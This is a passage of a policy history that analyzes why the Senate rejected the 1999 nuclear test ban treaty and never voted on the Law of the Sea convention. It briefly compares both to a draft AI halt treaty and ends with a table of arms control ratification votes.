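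During the August recess, Kyl and Coverdell put together briefing books of articles and memos against the treaty. They recruited two more conservatives and lined up former officials to speak to senators. By early September they had the 34 votes they needed, but Lott and Helms wanted at least 40 before risking a debate. Helms remembered that some opponents of the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention had given way under White House pressure, and he expected it to happen again.

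| Date in 1999 | Senators against the treaty |
|---|---|
| June | As many as 30 |
| Early September | 34 |
| End of September | 44 |
| October 13 (roll call) | 51 |

James Schlesinger probably did more than any other outsider to raise the number of senators opposed to the treaty from 34 to 44. He had been secretary of defense, secretary of energy, director of the CIA and chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, so few people could claim to know more about nuclear weapons policy. On September 21 he went through the treaty's flaws at a lunch for Republican senators, in a low-key talk that some of them later called the turning point. He then briefed smaller groups, and when Susan Collins, a moderate from Maine, wavered, he asked to see her alone and spent half an hour with her. Lott said that Schlesinger had influenced him more than anyone else.

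By the end of September, Kyl and Coverdell had 44 firm commitments. Helms said he would let the treaty out of committee, and the Republicans waited to see whether Democrats would keep asking for a vote.

### Lott's offer

On September 22, Senate Democrats and the White House agreed to propose a nonbinding resolution calling for hearings and a vote by March 31, 2000. Kimball reports that they discussed whether Lott might respond by calling a vote at short notice and thought it unlikely.

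Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, told Helms about the plan on September 29. Lott answered that no resolution was necessary and proposed ten hours of debate, with a vote by October 7. Democrats bargained for more time, and on October 1 the Senate agreed by unanimous consent to 14 hours of general debate and a vote as early as October 12. Each party's leader could offer one amendment to the resolution of ratification, which left almost no room to win over doubtful senators by negotiating conditions.

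The Democrats' beliefs about the votes help explain why they accepted these terms. In September the treaty's supporters thought that 20 to 25 senators were undecided and that they needed to win over about 15 of them. But once 34 senators had firmly committed to vote no, the treaty could not pass unless one of them broke that commitment or missed the vote. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, said afterward that he had expected open-minded Republicans to help work out revisions.

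Democrats also disliked the idea of refusing a vote. They had demanded one all summer, and without it the treaty would probably wait until at least 2001. Biden compared the choice to being shot either by an unknown killer or by one the whole world could identify.

The White House now campaigned hard for the treaty, but the opposition was prepared. Clinton's staff publicized an endorsement by 32 Nobel laureates, and Kyl produced a letter against the treaty from six former secretaries of defense. Defense Secretary William Cohen held a press conference in support, and Helms read out on the Senate floor what Cohen had said against a test ban as a Republican senator. A White House dinner for undecided Republicans went badly. According to Rees, Clinton slammed the table and complained about the hold Lott had over him.

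On the day of the vote, Lott and Daschle disagreed about whether the Senate had spent enough time on the treaty. In the Congressional Record (1999), Lott says that most treaties get 6 to 12 hours of floor debate and that this one would get 15 or 16. Daschle counters that the Senate gave the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles 23 days of committee hearings and nine days on the floor. Both may be right about floor time, but Lott's comparison leaves out the hearings, which for the test ban took three days in the week before the debate.

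### The technical dispute

#### Small tests and inspections

Witnesses on both sides agreed that monitoring would miss some tests. The negotiators' informal goal was a network that could detect a one-kiloton explosion (equal to 1,000 tons of TNT) if the country responsible did nothing to hide it. C. Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia, one of the three national laboratories responsible for American nuclear weapons, gave this figure to the Armed Services Committee in *Statement of C. Paul Robinson* (Robinson, 1999). A country could hide a larger test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which muffles the seismic signal. Even Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat who spoke for the treaty, conceded that very small or muffled tests might escape detection.

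The main disagreement was over whether such tests would matter. Cohen and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff testified that they would have no military significance. In the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, Kimball argues that a test below a few hundred tons reveals too little about how a modern thermonuclear weapon, which has two stages, would perform as a whole. Robinson thought that tests below a kiloton could still be useful for some designs. He warned that the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if it stopped testing entirely while others tested up to the limit of detection.

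These claims are compatible. A country that cheated might learn something useful from small tests without learning enough to build a new hydrogen bomb. Senators had to judge how much risk that posed, and those who distrusted Russia or China would naturally judge it differently from those who cared most about stopping new nuclear powers.

Opponents had a stronger case on inspections. Each inspection needed approval from at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council, so an American request needed the support of 29 other countries. The inspected country could also put an area of up to 50 square kilometers off limits. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it. Clinton answered that the United States was already trying to detect secret tests, and that the treaty would add new monitoring stations and a right to request inspections.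 The same objection would apply more strongly to the MIRI draft of an AI halt treaty, because China alone could block an inspection.

#### What counts as an explosion

The treaty does not define "nuclear explosion." American negotiators decided at the start that a definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems. Robinson told the committee that nobody had found wording for "zero yield" that would ban weapon tests while allowing laser fusion and other legitimate experiments.

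The United States interpreted the treaty as banning any explosive-driven chain reaction that sustains itself, however briefly. Under this interpretation, "hydronuclear" experiments, which release very little nuclear energy, were banned, but subcritical experiments were allowed. Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, said that Russia believed both kinds were legal and that some other countries believed neither was.

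The administration replied that Clinton had announced in August 1995 which kinds of work the United States would continue, and that every negotiating party had understood him. That protected American laboratories from a charge of cheating, but it did not establish what Russia had agreed to stop. Robinson pointed out that only the people conducting an experiment could tell whether it was allowed. He would have preferred to let every country experiment up to the limit of detection. Twelve years after the vote, Spring (2011) still objected to the missing definition in *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

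#### Keeping old weapons reliable

The United States had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. It relied instead on "stockpile stewardship," a program costing $4.5 billion a year that uses inspections, laboratory experiments and supercomputers to find and fix problems in aging warheads. Opponents doubted that the program could replace testing. Lott cited a 1987 report from the Livermore laboratory, which found that a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed tests after deployment to fix problems. In three-quarters of those cases, only testing had revealed the problem.

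Kimball answered with a 1996 study by all three laboratories. It covered about 830 defects found between 1958 and 1993. Nuclear tests had uncovered fewer than 1 percent of them, nearly all in weapons that had since left the arsenal. The two sets of figures are compatible because Lott was counting designs and Kimball was counting defects. A few faults that only testing could reveal might affect many designs and still be a tiny share of all recorded defects. Kimball's figures are better evidence about the weapons the United States still had in 1999, because those designs were newer and had been thoroughly tested.

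The directors of the three laboratories testified on October 7, and both sides quoted them. They had agreed to support a complete ban in 1995, when the White House asked what it would take to get them "on-board." The result was six promises known as the safeguards, which included a well-funded stewardship program, the ability to resume testing, and better monitoring. The most important was Safeguard F, under which the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if officials could no longer certify a weapon type critical to deterrence.

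Tarter (1999), who directed Livermore, testified in *Stockpile Stewardship and a Comprehensive Test Ban* that the program had "an excellent chance" of success but was "not a sure thing." He worried that most scientists with testing experience would be gone within a decade, and that every year the program had received less money than requested. But the laboratories had reviewed the arsenal each year and had not yet found a problem that required a test. Robinson feared that future governments would let the safeguards lapse. He recalled that after the 1963 treaty, the budget for keeping the country ready to test had fallen by about half each year.

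When Carl Levin, the Michigan Democrat who had supported SALT II, pressed the directors, they said they supported the treaty as long as it came with the safeguards and the money. They repeated this in a joint letter the next day. Their position was consistent, but opponents needed only the part about uncertainty, because even the people best qualified to judge could not guarantee that untested weapons would work forever.

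#### A permanent ban

Schlesinger was particularly critical of the treaty's unlimited duration. If, as he argued, confidence in the weapons was bound to decline without testing, the risk would keep growing for as long as the United States stayed in the treaty. The administration replied that the United States could use the withdrawal clause, backed by Safeguard F. To rely on that, a senator had to believe that a future president would publicly admit that an important American weapon might not work, and then leave a popular treaty to fix it.

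The Senate could not solve this problem by adding a condition, because shortening the treaty would have required new negotiations. Early in the talks, the United States had sought an easy exit after ten years, but other countries would not grant it. Thomas Graham, a former arms control official, explained why at a press conference after the vote. Countries without nuclear weapons, he says in the Arms Control Association's *Damage Assessment*, would have limited their own promise not to acquire them to ten years as well.

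### Why Lugar voted no

Lugar had helped to steer five major arms control treaties through the Senate, so supporters of the test ban needed him more than almost any other Republican. On October 7 he came out against it. His *Statement by Senator Lugar (R-IN) in Opposition of the CTBT* (Lugar, 1999) raised most of the objections above and added one about enforcement. The treaty's main punishment for illegal testing was sanctions, which he thought countries determined to build a bomb would accept. Any serious violator would also have already broken the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and Lugar did not see why a second promise would stop it. He also feared that an ineffective treaty would discredit the better ones he had worked for.

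Cohen answered for the administration that without test explosions, a country could not have high confidence in new weapon designs. Despite his doubts, Robinson agreed that a country would probably need tests to develop a powerful and varied arsenal, although South Africa had shown that a country could build a few basic bombs without them. The test ban was therefore more likely to slow the growth of arsenals than to keep countries from getting their first weapons. Clinton had promised more than that, and Lugar judged the treaty by what Clinton had promised.

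Lugar also complained that the Senate was taking up the treaty in an "abrupt and truncated manner," and that many senators knew little about it. He blamed Clinton for failing, over several years, to make the case for it. Slade Gorton, a Republican from Washington state, called Lugar's announcement "fatal" to the treaty. By the end of the next day, three other Republicans whom supporters had hoped to win over, John Warner, Pete Domenici and Chuck Hagel, had also declared against it.

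### The attempts to postpone

Daschle and Lott were already discussing a delay by October 5. Lott insisted that Clinton request the postponement and promise not to bring the treaty back during his presidency. Clinton made the request in writing on October 11 but refused to make the promise. His spokesman said that the White House could not promise to leave the treaty aside no matter what happened in the world. India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons the year before, and the administration wanted to be able to respond if they tested again.

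Sixty-two senators signed a letter on October 12 asking to put off the vote until the next Congress. Twenty-four of them were Republicans, including Lugar, Warner and Domenici. Daschle offered the same day not to try to reschedule the vote before 2001 "absent unforeseen changes in the international situation." He and Lott came close to a deal on this basis.

But the Senate had scheduled the vote by unanimous consent, so any one senator could block a change. That evening Helms, Kyl and Coverdell told Lott they would not accept the compromise, and James Inhofe of Oklahoma said he would block it. One of their arguments rested on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a country that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose while ratification is pending. Kyl had circulated a note to this effect from Douglas Feith, a former Pentagon official. It implied that postponing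 the vote would leave the United States bound not to test, just as if it had approved the treaty.

Democrats could still try to block a vote on the treaty. The Senate had set the treaty aside to deal with a farm bill and needed a simple majority to return to it, so the motion to return would fail if the 45 Democrats and five of the Republicans who had signed the letter voted against it. Lott treated the vote as a test of his leadership, and all 55 senators outside the Democratic caucus supported him, including the four Republicans who voted for the treaty a few hours later.

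### The vote

| Senators | Yes | No | "Present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 Democrats | 44 | 0 | 1 |
| 54 Republicans | 4 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 independent | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The four Republicans in favor were John Chafee of Rhode Island, Jeffords of Vermont, Gordon Smith of Oregon and Specter of Pennsylvania. The independent was Robert Smith of New Hampshire, a conservative elected as a Republican. If he is counted with his old party, 4 of its 55 senators, or about 7 percent, voted for the treaty. Approval required 22 of them, or 40 percent, even if every Democrat voted in favor.

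Robert Byrd, who had been majority leader during the fight over SALT II, was the only Democrat who did not vote yes, answering "present" instead. Earlier that day, Lott had refused his request to speak for 15 minutes before the motion to return to the treaty, and Byrd had told the Senate how much this offended him.

The failed resolution included Clinton's six safeguards, which Daschle had added as his one amendment. Clinton said the United States would keep its testing moratorium anyway.

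### Politics or substance?

Lott insisted the next day that the vote had been only about the substance of the treaty. In the U.S. Department of State's *Republicans Want Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1999), Kyl likewise denies that Republicans had meant to embarrass Clinton and says that the treaty failed only because it would have harmed the country. The conservative writers William Kristol and Robert Kagan made the case more forcefully in the Washington Examiner's *The Senate Republicans' Finest Hour* (1999). They argued that Republicans who opposed the treaty could hardly have been chasing votes, because polls showed that most voters wanted it.

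That argument is weaker than it looks, because 16 of the 17 Republicans facing reelection had told Kyl and Coverdell that they wanted the treaty settled before 2000. They knew the issue might hurt them, and Lott's schedule reduced that risk. Politics therefore helps explain when and how the Senate voted, even if it does not explain why so many Republicans opposed the treaty.

Kimball blames political miscalculation by the treaty's supporters, deep partisan divisions, senators' poor grasp of the issues and Clinton's failure to campaign. A decade after the vote, in *Learning from the 1999 Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kimball (2009) still held that the treaty's substance had mattered less than these failures and divisions. John Isaacs, an arms control lobbyist, called the final weeks three parts politics to one part substance. He thought Republicans despised Clinton so much that they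 would damage national security to hurt him. But he also admitted that he and his allies had misjudged the Senate and had not expected to lose Warner, Domenici and Lugar.

The best evidence for Kimball's view is the vote on the motion to return to the treaty. Twenty-four Republicans had signed a letter asking for a delay, but the next day none of them voted for one. Concerns about seismology or warheads can't explain that. They supported their leader on a procedural vote, knowing it would lead to an outcome they had just asked him to avoid.

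But hostility to Clinton cannot fully explain the vote. Lugar, Warner, Domenici and Lott had all voted for the Chemical Weapons Convention under the same president two years earlier. Impeachment had made relations much worse since then, but Lugar's statement is a detailed criticism of the test ban treaty itself, and the laboratory directors had raised several of the same problems under oath. Many Republicans who voted no supported the moratorium on testing but objected to giving up the right to test forever in return for promises they could not fully check.

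Most senators were not experts and relied on people they trusted. Rich Galen, a Republican strategist, told Salon (1999) that Republicans had been listening to men like Schlesinger, who said it was a bad treaty. This makes it difficult to separate the influence of the arguments from that of party loyalty. Schlesinger's arguments were serious, but Republicans heard them at private lunches that Kyl had arranged, weeks before any committee called a witness on the other side. The White House had equally qualified supporters, including four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Michael Lubell, who handled public affairs for the American Physical Society, complained that the White House had spent two years avoiding the Republicans most likely to listen to those supporters.

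The treaty's design and the way Republicans handled it hurt its chances more together than either would have alone. Because the ban was complete and permanent, senators needed confidence about the distant future to support it, such as how a warhead would age over 50 years. Some of them might have gained that confidence from months of hearings, or accepted the risk in return for stronger conditions, but Lott's schedule gave them only 12 days and one amendment from each side.

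A slower process alone would probably not have been enough. Graham thought several months of hearings could conceivably have produced a two-thirds majority, and Isaacs believed Clinton could have roused the public in about six weeks. The vote count suggests they were too hopeful. As many as 30 Republicans already opposed the treaty in June, before Schlesinger's lunch and before the Senate had scheduled anything. By the end of September, Kyl had 44 firm commitments, which left supporters only 11 senators to win over outside the Democratic caucus. With all 11 and every Democrat, the treaty would have had 56 votes, and Clinton would still have had to persuade another 11 senators to go back on their word to Kyl.

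## Why has the Law of the Sea convention never been put to a Senate vote?

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea sets rules for nearly every use of the oceans, from fishing to the passage of warships. Although it is not an arms control treaty, it makes a useful comparison with SALT II and the test ban because it had much broader support. Presidents Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama all wanted the Senate to approve it, as did the Navy, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the oil industry and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The Foreign Relations Committee endorsed it by 19 votes to 0 in 2004 and by 17 to 4 in 2007, but the full Senate did not vote on it either time. In July 2012, 34 Republican senators stopped a third attempt by announcing that they would vote no.

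### Reagan's objection and the 1994 revision

Under the convention, a coastal country can claim the sea out to 12 nautical miles as its territory. It has sole rights to fish, oil and other resources out to 200 miles, and to seabed resources beyond that if its continental shelf extends farther. In return, foreign ships and aircraft, including military ones, keep broad rights of passage. The United States benefits from both the resource rights and the passage rights. It has the world's largest 200-mile zone and a shelf that may extend 600 miles out in the Arctic, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on the Law of the Sea* (2007), and its armed forces rely on passage rights every day.

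The dispute began over mining in the deep seabed, which belongs to no country. The convention puts this mining under the International Seabed Authority. When negotiators finished the text in 1982, President Ronald Reagan refused to sign it. *The Law of the Sea Convention* (Lugar, 2004) lists his objections: the United States had too little say in mining decisions, industrialized countries would have to hand over technology, and the rules limited production and burdened private companies with costs and regulation. In 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would follow the rest of the convention anyway, as it still does.

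President George H.W. Bush started new negotiations in 1990. The resulting 1994 agreement dropped the technology transfers and production limits and guaranteed the United States a permanent seat on the Authority's Council if it joined. Clinton sent the convention and the new agreement to the Senate that October.

Supporters have argued since then that the 1994 agreement settled Reagan's complaints. Two Republican opponents, Jim DeMint of South Carolina and David Vitter of Louisiana, replied in minority views attached to the committee's 2007 report. They quoted Reagan's diary for June 29, 1982, which records a decision not to sign "even without seabed mining provisions." The entry is good evidence that he objected to more than the mining rules. But it doesn't give his reasons, and in 1983 he publicly accepted everything except those rules.

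### Two committee votes and no floor vote

The convention had no chance while Jesse Helms was the leading Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee. Richard Lugar, who replaced him in 2003, supported it, and the Bush administration had put it on a list of five "urgent" treaties. Lugar held two hearings that October. He later said that over the next four months the committee heard from only one opponent, a private individual whom the staff invited to submit written testimony but who did not.

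Organized opposition appeared only after the committee's unanimous vote in February 2004. Conservative groups asked hundreds of thousands of activists to tell their senators to block the convention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conservative Opposition Leaves U.N. Accord in Dry Dock*. One was the Eagle Forum, whose founder, Phyllis Schlafly, called all such UN treaties invasions of American sovereignty. In March, James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, raised worries at another committee's hearing. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Sea law hits rough waters in US Senate* reported that supporters had until then expected the full Senate to approve the convention easily.

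They may well have been right about the votes. But Majority Leader Bill Frist controlled the calendar, and his spokeswoman said that, given the controversy, there was probably no time for the convention that year. When Lugar asked Bush to save the convention, the president only nodded, according to one of Lugar's aides. Another congressional aide, who opposed the convention, told the Los Angeles Times that with an election coming, the White House wanted to avoid "a big civil war" among Republicans.

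After the Democrats won the Senate in 2006, Joseph Biden became the committee's chairman. He pressed Bush for a public declaration of support to head off conservative opposition, and the White House quietly issued one in May 2007, as The Washington Times (2007) reported. On October 31 the committee approved the convention again. All 11 Democrats voted for it, but only six of the ten Republicans did. One of the six, Bob Corker of Tennessee, said he was just moving the process along and would study the issue before a floor vote.

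By then, Republican leaders were trying to get 34 signatures on a letter against the convention. The Washington Times reported the next day that they hoped the letter would persuade Bush and the Democrats to put off a vote. DeMint thought they had "a good shot" at 34. Jon Kyl, who had organized the defeat of the test ban, told reporters the convention didn't have the votes to pass. The Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, also came out against it that fall, according to a news report reposted by ITSSD Journal (2008). Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader, had promised a floor vote but never held one.

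### The 2012 campaign

Obama's administration listed the convention as a priority in 2009, then neglected it in 2010 and 2011 while busy with health care, according to Bonner's *Neo-Isolationists Scuttle UNCLOS* (2013). John Kerry, the new committee chairman, tried to arrange hearings in 2011. Lugar wanted them delayed until after his primary election in Indiana, apparently because he feared that promoting the convention would hurt him with conservative voters, the Foreign Policy Association reported. He lost the primary in May 2012. Kerry opened the hearings later that month, less than six months before a presidential election, and said he did not intend to hold a vote until after the election.

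The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Law of the Sea Convention* (2013) shows that Kerry called 17 witnesses over three days, 15 of whom supported the convention. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta and General Martin Dempsey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, appeared together on the first day. Six admirals and generals followed, and later the heads of the Chamber of Commerce, the American Petroleum Institute, the National Association of Manufacturers and Verizon. The two opponents were Donald Rumsfeld, Bush's former defense secretary, and Steven Groves of the Heritage Foundation.

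Meanwhile, the opponents were collecting names. DeMint, Inhofe and Mike Lee of Utah led a letter to Reid that had circulated in the Senate for months. On July 16 DeMint announced that four more Republicans had come out against the convention. One of them, Mike Johanns of Nebraska, brought the letter to 31 names. Johnny Isakson of Georgia, who had voted no in committee in 2007, wrote separately to Kerry. Rob Portman of Ohio and Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire sent Reid a joint letter, knowing that they brought the opposition to 34, enough to block ratification. In their press release, reposted by Mass Discussion (2012), they counted the 32 senators already opposed and called the convention "dead in the water in this Congress."

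Thirteen of the Senate's 47 Republicans had made no pledge. If all 13 had joined the 53 members of the Democratic caucus in voting for the convention, it would have had 66 votes, one too few. To win, Kerry had to persuade at least one of the 34 to switch sides without losing anyone else. Inhofe told VOA that the real number of opponents was higher than 34.

Kerry's office did not accept the count as final. His spokeswoman told The Washington Times (2012) that it was "just a snapshot" taken during a heated campaign, and that the Senate would eventually approve the convention. Reporters had named both Portman and Ayotte as possible running mates for Mitt Romney, the Republican presidential candidate, so some supporters hoped the two would reconsider after the November election. Ambition may explain the timing of their letter. But Democrats kept control of the Senate for two more years after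 the election, and the convention still did not advance. The committee's page, *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, dates the last action to June 28, 2012, the day of Kerry's last hearing.

### Why a letter was enough

A public pledge to oppose the treaty by 34 senators, enough to block it, has no legal force, and any of them can change their mind. It works because it discourages the majority leader from scheduling a debate, and because the other senators, including those who privately support the treaty, would rather not cast a controversial vote on a treaty that would fail anyway.

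The pledge also makes compromise harder. The committee had written 24 declarations and understandings into its 2007 resolution of ratification, partly to win over doubtful senators. In 2012 Kerry never reached a committee vote on a new resolution, so he had no text to bargain over. The signers had also told voters that they opposed the convention itself, and a senator who has said that cannot easily switch in return for a better-worded understanding.

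Kyl had used the opposite tactic against the test ban in 1999. He kept his count quiet, and Democrats kept demanding a vote they were bound to lose. Opponents of the Law of the Sea convention published their count because they wanted no vote at all. This was safer, since they never had to defend their position against the Joint Chiefs in a floor debate, but it left the convention pending in the Senate. The Daily Signal, the Heritage Foundation's news site, promised to keep fighting until a president withdrew it.

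It is difficult to say how much of this was Heritage's doing. Its lobbying arm, Heritage Action, says it led the conservative campaign. Heritage Action (2012) describes months of calls, emails, letters to newspapers and requests for meetings with senators in the statement it published with the list of 34 names. The foundation published four reports by Groves against the convention in the year before the hearings. IPS's *U.S.: Republicans Sink Law of the Sea Ratification for Now* (2012) says that David Addington, formerly Vice President Dick Cheney's chief of staff, played a key part in organizing the opposition from the foundation.

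But Heritage Action did not exist until 2010. The Eagle Forum and its allies had already stalled the convention in 2004, and in 2007 DeMint thought that 34 signatures were within reach. Heritage Action probably did more to turn existing opposition into firm commitments than to create new opponents.

Elections did more to increase the opposition. Sixteen of the 34 had joined the Senate since the committee's 2007 vote, counting Dan Coats of Indiana, who had returned after an earlier stint. Portman, Johanns and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin held seats that in 2007 had belonged to committee members who voted for the convention. Lee had replaced Bob Bennett, a Republican incumbent whom Utah Republicans refused to renominate in 2010. No Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee voted against the convention in 2004. Four of ten did in 2007, and by July 2012 seven of nine had pledged to oppose it.

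Lugar's request for a delay is the clearest sign that primaries affected the convention directly. He was its best-known Republican supporter, and even he did not want to be seen promoting it while Republican voters were choosing their candidate. But none of the 34 senators said they signed out of fear of a primary challenge, and many plainly disliked the convention on principle.

### Sovereignty, royalties and courts

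The letter with 31 names called the convention "inconsistent with American values and sovereignty." Much of the objection concerned the Seabed Authority. DeMint and Vitter had complained in 2007 that the United States would pay 22 percent of the Authority's budget in return for one vote among more than 150, with no veto. They were right about voting in the Authority's Assembly, where every member country has one vote. But the Senate Foreign Relations Committee said that under the 1994 agreement, any decision that placed a substantive obligation on the United States or had financial implications would need American consent. It added that the Authority was not a UN institution and had fewer than 40 employees.

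The supporters' reading of the text was stronger, but a veto did not satisfy senators who objected to creating an international body with any authority over Americans. DeMint and Vitter quoted James Malone, Reagan's chief negotiator on the convention, who thought it was a plan to redistribute the world's wealth, even after the 1994 revision. An AI halt treaty like the MIRI draft would draw the same objection with much better reason. The Seabed Authority governed an industry that barely existed, while the AI treaty's inspectors would work inside American data centers and its technical body could ban lines of research.

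The dispute over royalties was also partly about the Authority. If a country produces oil or gas from its continental shelf more than 200 miles out, the convention requires payments of up to 7 percent, which the Authority passes on to other member countries. Opponents called this an international tax. DeMint and Vitter said it applied to any oil or gas from the outer continental shelf, a considerable overstatement because drilling within 200 miles is exempt.

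Supporters replied that the United States would be able to veto how the Authority distributed the money, as Brookings' *Outlaw of the Sea* explains. They also pointed out that oil companies wanted the convention despite the payments, because drilling that far out is expensive and they wanted secure legal title before investing. The companies' support shows that the payments were a reasonable price for the industry, but it does not address the objection that no international organization should collect money from American production at all.

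The third complaint was that other countries could take the United States to court. Members of the convention must accept binding settlement of many kinds of dispute, but they can choose among several forums and exclude certain subjects. In its 2007 resolution, the committee chose arbitration over the convention's own tribunal in Hamburg. It also excluded disputes over sea boundaries, military activities and some law enforcement, along with any dispute before the UN Security Council. It added that each country alone decides which of its activities are military.

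DeMint and Vitter pointed out that the convention does not say this, so a tribunal might decide for itself. They had a point, because the convention forbids reservations except where it expressly allows them, and a declaration cannot change what the text requires. The Senate could therefore state its reading of "military activities" but not force anyone else to adopt it. The State Department did confirm in writing that it regarded spying at sea as military.

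They also warned of lawsuits over pollution from land, which they feared would impose the Kyoto Protocol on climate change indirectly. Ireland had sued Britain under the convention over a nuclear plant on the British coast, and the Hamburg tribunal had accepted jurisdiction. The committee answered that countries only have to "take into account" international rules on pollution from land, and that nobody could bring the United States before a tribunal over such pollution. The Irish case suggests that another government might still try to sue.

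A narrower, constitutional objection was that the convention requires member countries to enforce rulings of its seabed mining chamber as they would rulings of their own highest court. The committee conceded that this might be a problem in American courts, and its resolution made enforcement depend on a later act of Congress. Portman and Ayotte raised the issue again in 2012, according to Opinio Juris' *US Will Not Join the Law of the Sea Treaty*. They preferred to settle maritime questions through bilateral deals and voluntary arbitration. Bonner thought senators who argued this way had misunderstood the alternative, which for an American company abroad is often a local court in a country with a weak legal system.

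### Why the endorsements failed

Lugar thought the military's support should have been decisive. He said in 2004 that anyone who opposed the convention on security grounds had to claim that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the chief of naval operations and the president were all wrong. But most opponents did not need to claim that. Portman and Ayotte agreed that writing the Navy's navigation rights into law was an admirable goal. They and Addington held that the Navy could protect those rights without the convention, as it had for decades. This argument let senators reject the admirals' advice while still presenting themselves as supporters of the Navy.

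The United States was already following the convention's rules and enjoying most of its benefits, so the Senate's inaction caused no visible harm. Kerry argued that the country was losing influence over how the rules developed, and Lockheed Martin's chief executive wrote to him that American firms could not get seabed mining rights through their own government. These were real losses, but few voters would ever notice them. Lugar himself observed that the convention would still govern the oceans whether or not the United States joined, unlike the test ban, which could not take effect without it.

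The convention's business supporters had plenty of money and access. The Chamber of Commerce, the manufacturers' association and the oil institute jointly ran full-page newspaper advertisements during the hearings. But Portman, a former trade official whom the Chamber had long supported, signed a letter opposing the convention. Most of these companies saw the convention as one useful measure among many, and a senator who voted no could expect to keep their support on taxes and trade. The activists who called Senate offices saw it as a test of whether a senator would defend American sovereignty. DeMint said in 2007 that his office had heard enough from the public to know there was "a rising tide" against the convention.

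Presidential support was also weaker than it looked. Bush called the convention urgent but would not fight his own party over it in 2004, and his legislative staff undermined him, according to The Washington Note's *International Treaties and the US Senate*. Obama did not make a serious effort until his fourth year. Lugar warned in 2004 that if such a broad coalition could not get the convention approved, the Senate would probably not accept a multilateral solution to any problem. His prediction was too pessimistic, but the case shows that endorsements from generals and chief executives won't get a treaty approved when its opponents care more about it than its supporters do.

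### The attempt to revive it

In July 2025, seven senators introduced a resolution urging the Senate to approve the convention. Three of them were Republicans: Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana and Todd Young of Indiana. The resolution is nonbinding, and similar ones in 2019 and 2023 did not lead to a vote on the convention. Congress Docket's *A resolution calling upon the Senate to give its advice and consent* (2025) shows that the latest resolution was referred to the Foreign Relations Committee on July 22 and lists no action since.

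The convention's Senate sponsors rely heavily on the argument that joining would help the United States against China. Senator Todd Young says in his office's *Young, Colleagues Reintroduce Resolution Calling on U.S. Senate to Ratify UN Convention* (2025) that the United States cannot give up leadership on maritime issues to China and needs "a seat at the table." China belongs to the convention but claims far more of the South China Sea than it allows. According to the Senate resolution *Calling upon the Senate to give its advice and consent* (2025), the tribunal hearing the Philippines' case against those claims refused a US request to send an observer because the United States was not a member. The resolution also quotes many admirals who say that American protests against China would carry more weight if the United States had joined.

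Kerry made this argument in 2012, when China produced about 90 percent of the world's rare earth minerals and was pressing its claims at sea, but he did not persuade the 34 opposing senators. Opponents can also cite the Philippine case. The tribunal ruled against China in 2016, and China rejected the ruling and kept militarizing the area. Membership might have given the United States a place at the proceedings, but it would not have made China comply. A senator who already doubts that Beijing keeps its promises could take the case as a reason to trust treaties less.

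The resolution has since gained five more sponsors, all Democrats, according to BillTrack50. Even if the whole Democratic caucus voted for the convention, it would need 20 Republican votes, and only three Republicans have sponsored the resolution.

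## What did the treaties that reached two-thirds have that these lacked?

The Senate has approved most of the major arms control treaties that reached a final vote, several of them almost unanimously. The table covers eight of these, an environmental treaty from 2022, and a disability rights treaty that fell five votes short in 2012. The last column gives the crossover rate, the share of senators in the party more opposed to a treaty who still voted for it. Republicans were the more opposed party in every contested vote.

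| Treaty | Vote | President | Senate | Result | Crossover rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban (no nuclear tests except underground) | Sept. 24, 1963 | Democrat | 67 D, 33 R | 80–19 | 76% |
| ABM (limits on missile defenses) | Aug. 3, 1972 | Republican | 55 D, 45 R | 88–2 | 97–98% |
| INF (no medium-range missiles) | May 27, 1988 | Republican | 54 D, 46 R | 93–5 | 91% |
| START I (cuts in long-range nuclear forces) | Oct. 1, 1992 | Republican | 57 D, 43 R | 93–6 | 88% |
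| START II (further cuts) | Jan. 26, 1996 | Democrat | 53 R, 46 D | 87–4 | 91% |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Apr. 24, 1997 | Democrat | 55 R, 45 D | 74–26 | 53% |
| Moscow Treaty (fewer deployed warheads) | Mar. 6, 2003 | Republican | 51 R, 49 D | 95–0 | 100% |
| New START (lower limits on long-range forces) | Dec. 22, 2010 | Democrat | 58 D, 42 R | 71–26 | 33% |
| Disabilities Convention | Dec. 4, 2012 | Democrat | 53 D, 47 R | 61–38, failed | 17% |
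| Kigali Amendment (fewer climate-warming refrigerants) | Sept. 21, 2022 | Democrat | 50 D, 50 R | 69–27 | 44% |

Independents count with the party they sat with, and the crossover rate leaves out senators who did not vote.

Republican presidents had little trouble getting two-thirds of the Senate to approve arms control treaties. START I won the votes of 38 of 43 Republicans (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress*). Only two senators, one from each party, opposed the ABM Treaty. Lang (2017), in *SMDC History*, writes that they thought it immoral to give up a means of defending the population. No senator voted against the Moscow Treaty (Senate Democrats, *Senate Roll Call Vote #00043*). At an Arms Control Association press conference in 1999, the arms control lobbyist John Isaacs called the advantage of Republican presidents an old maxim of his field.

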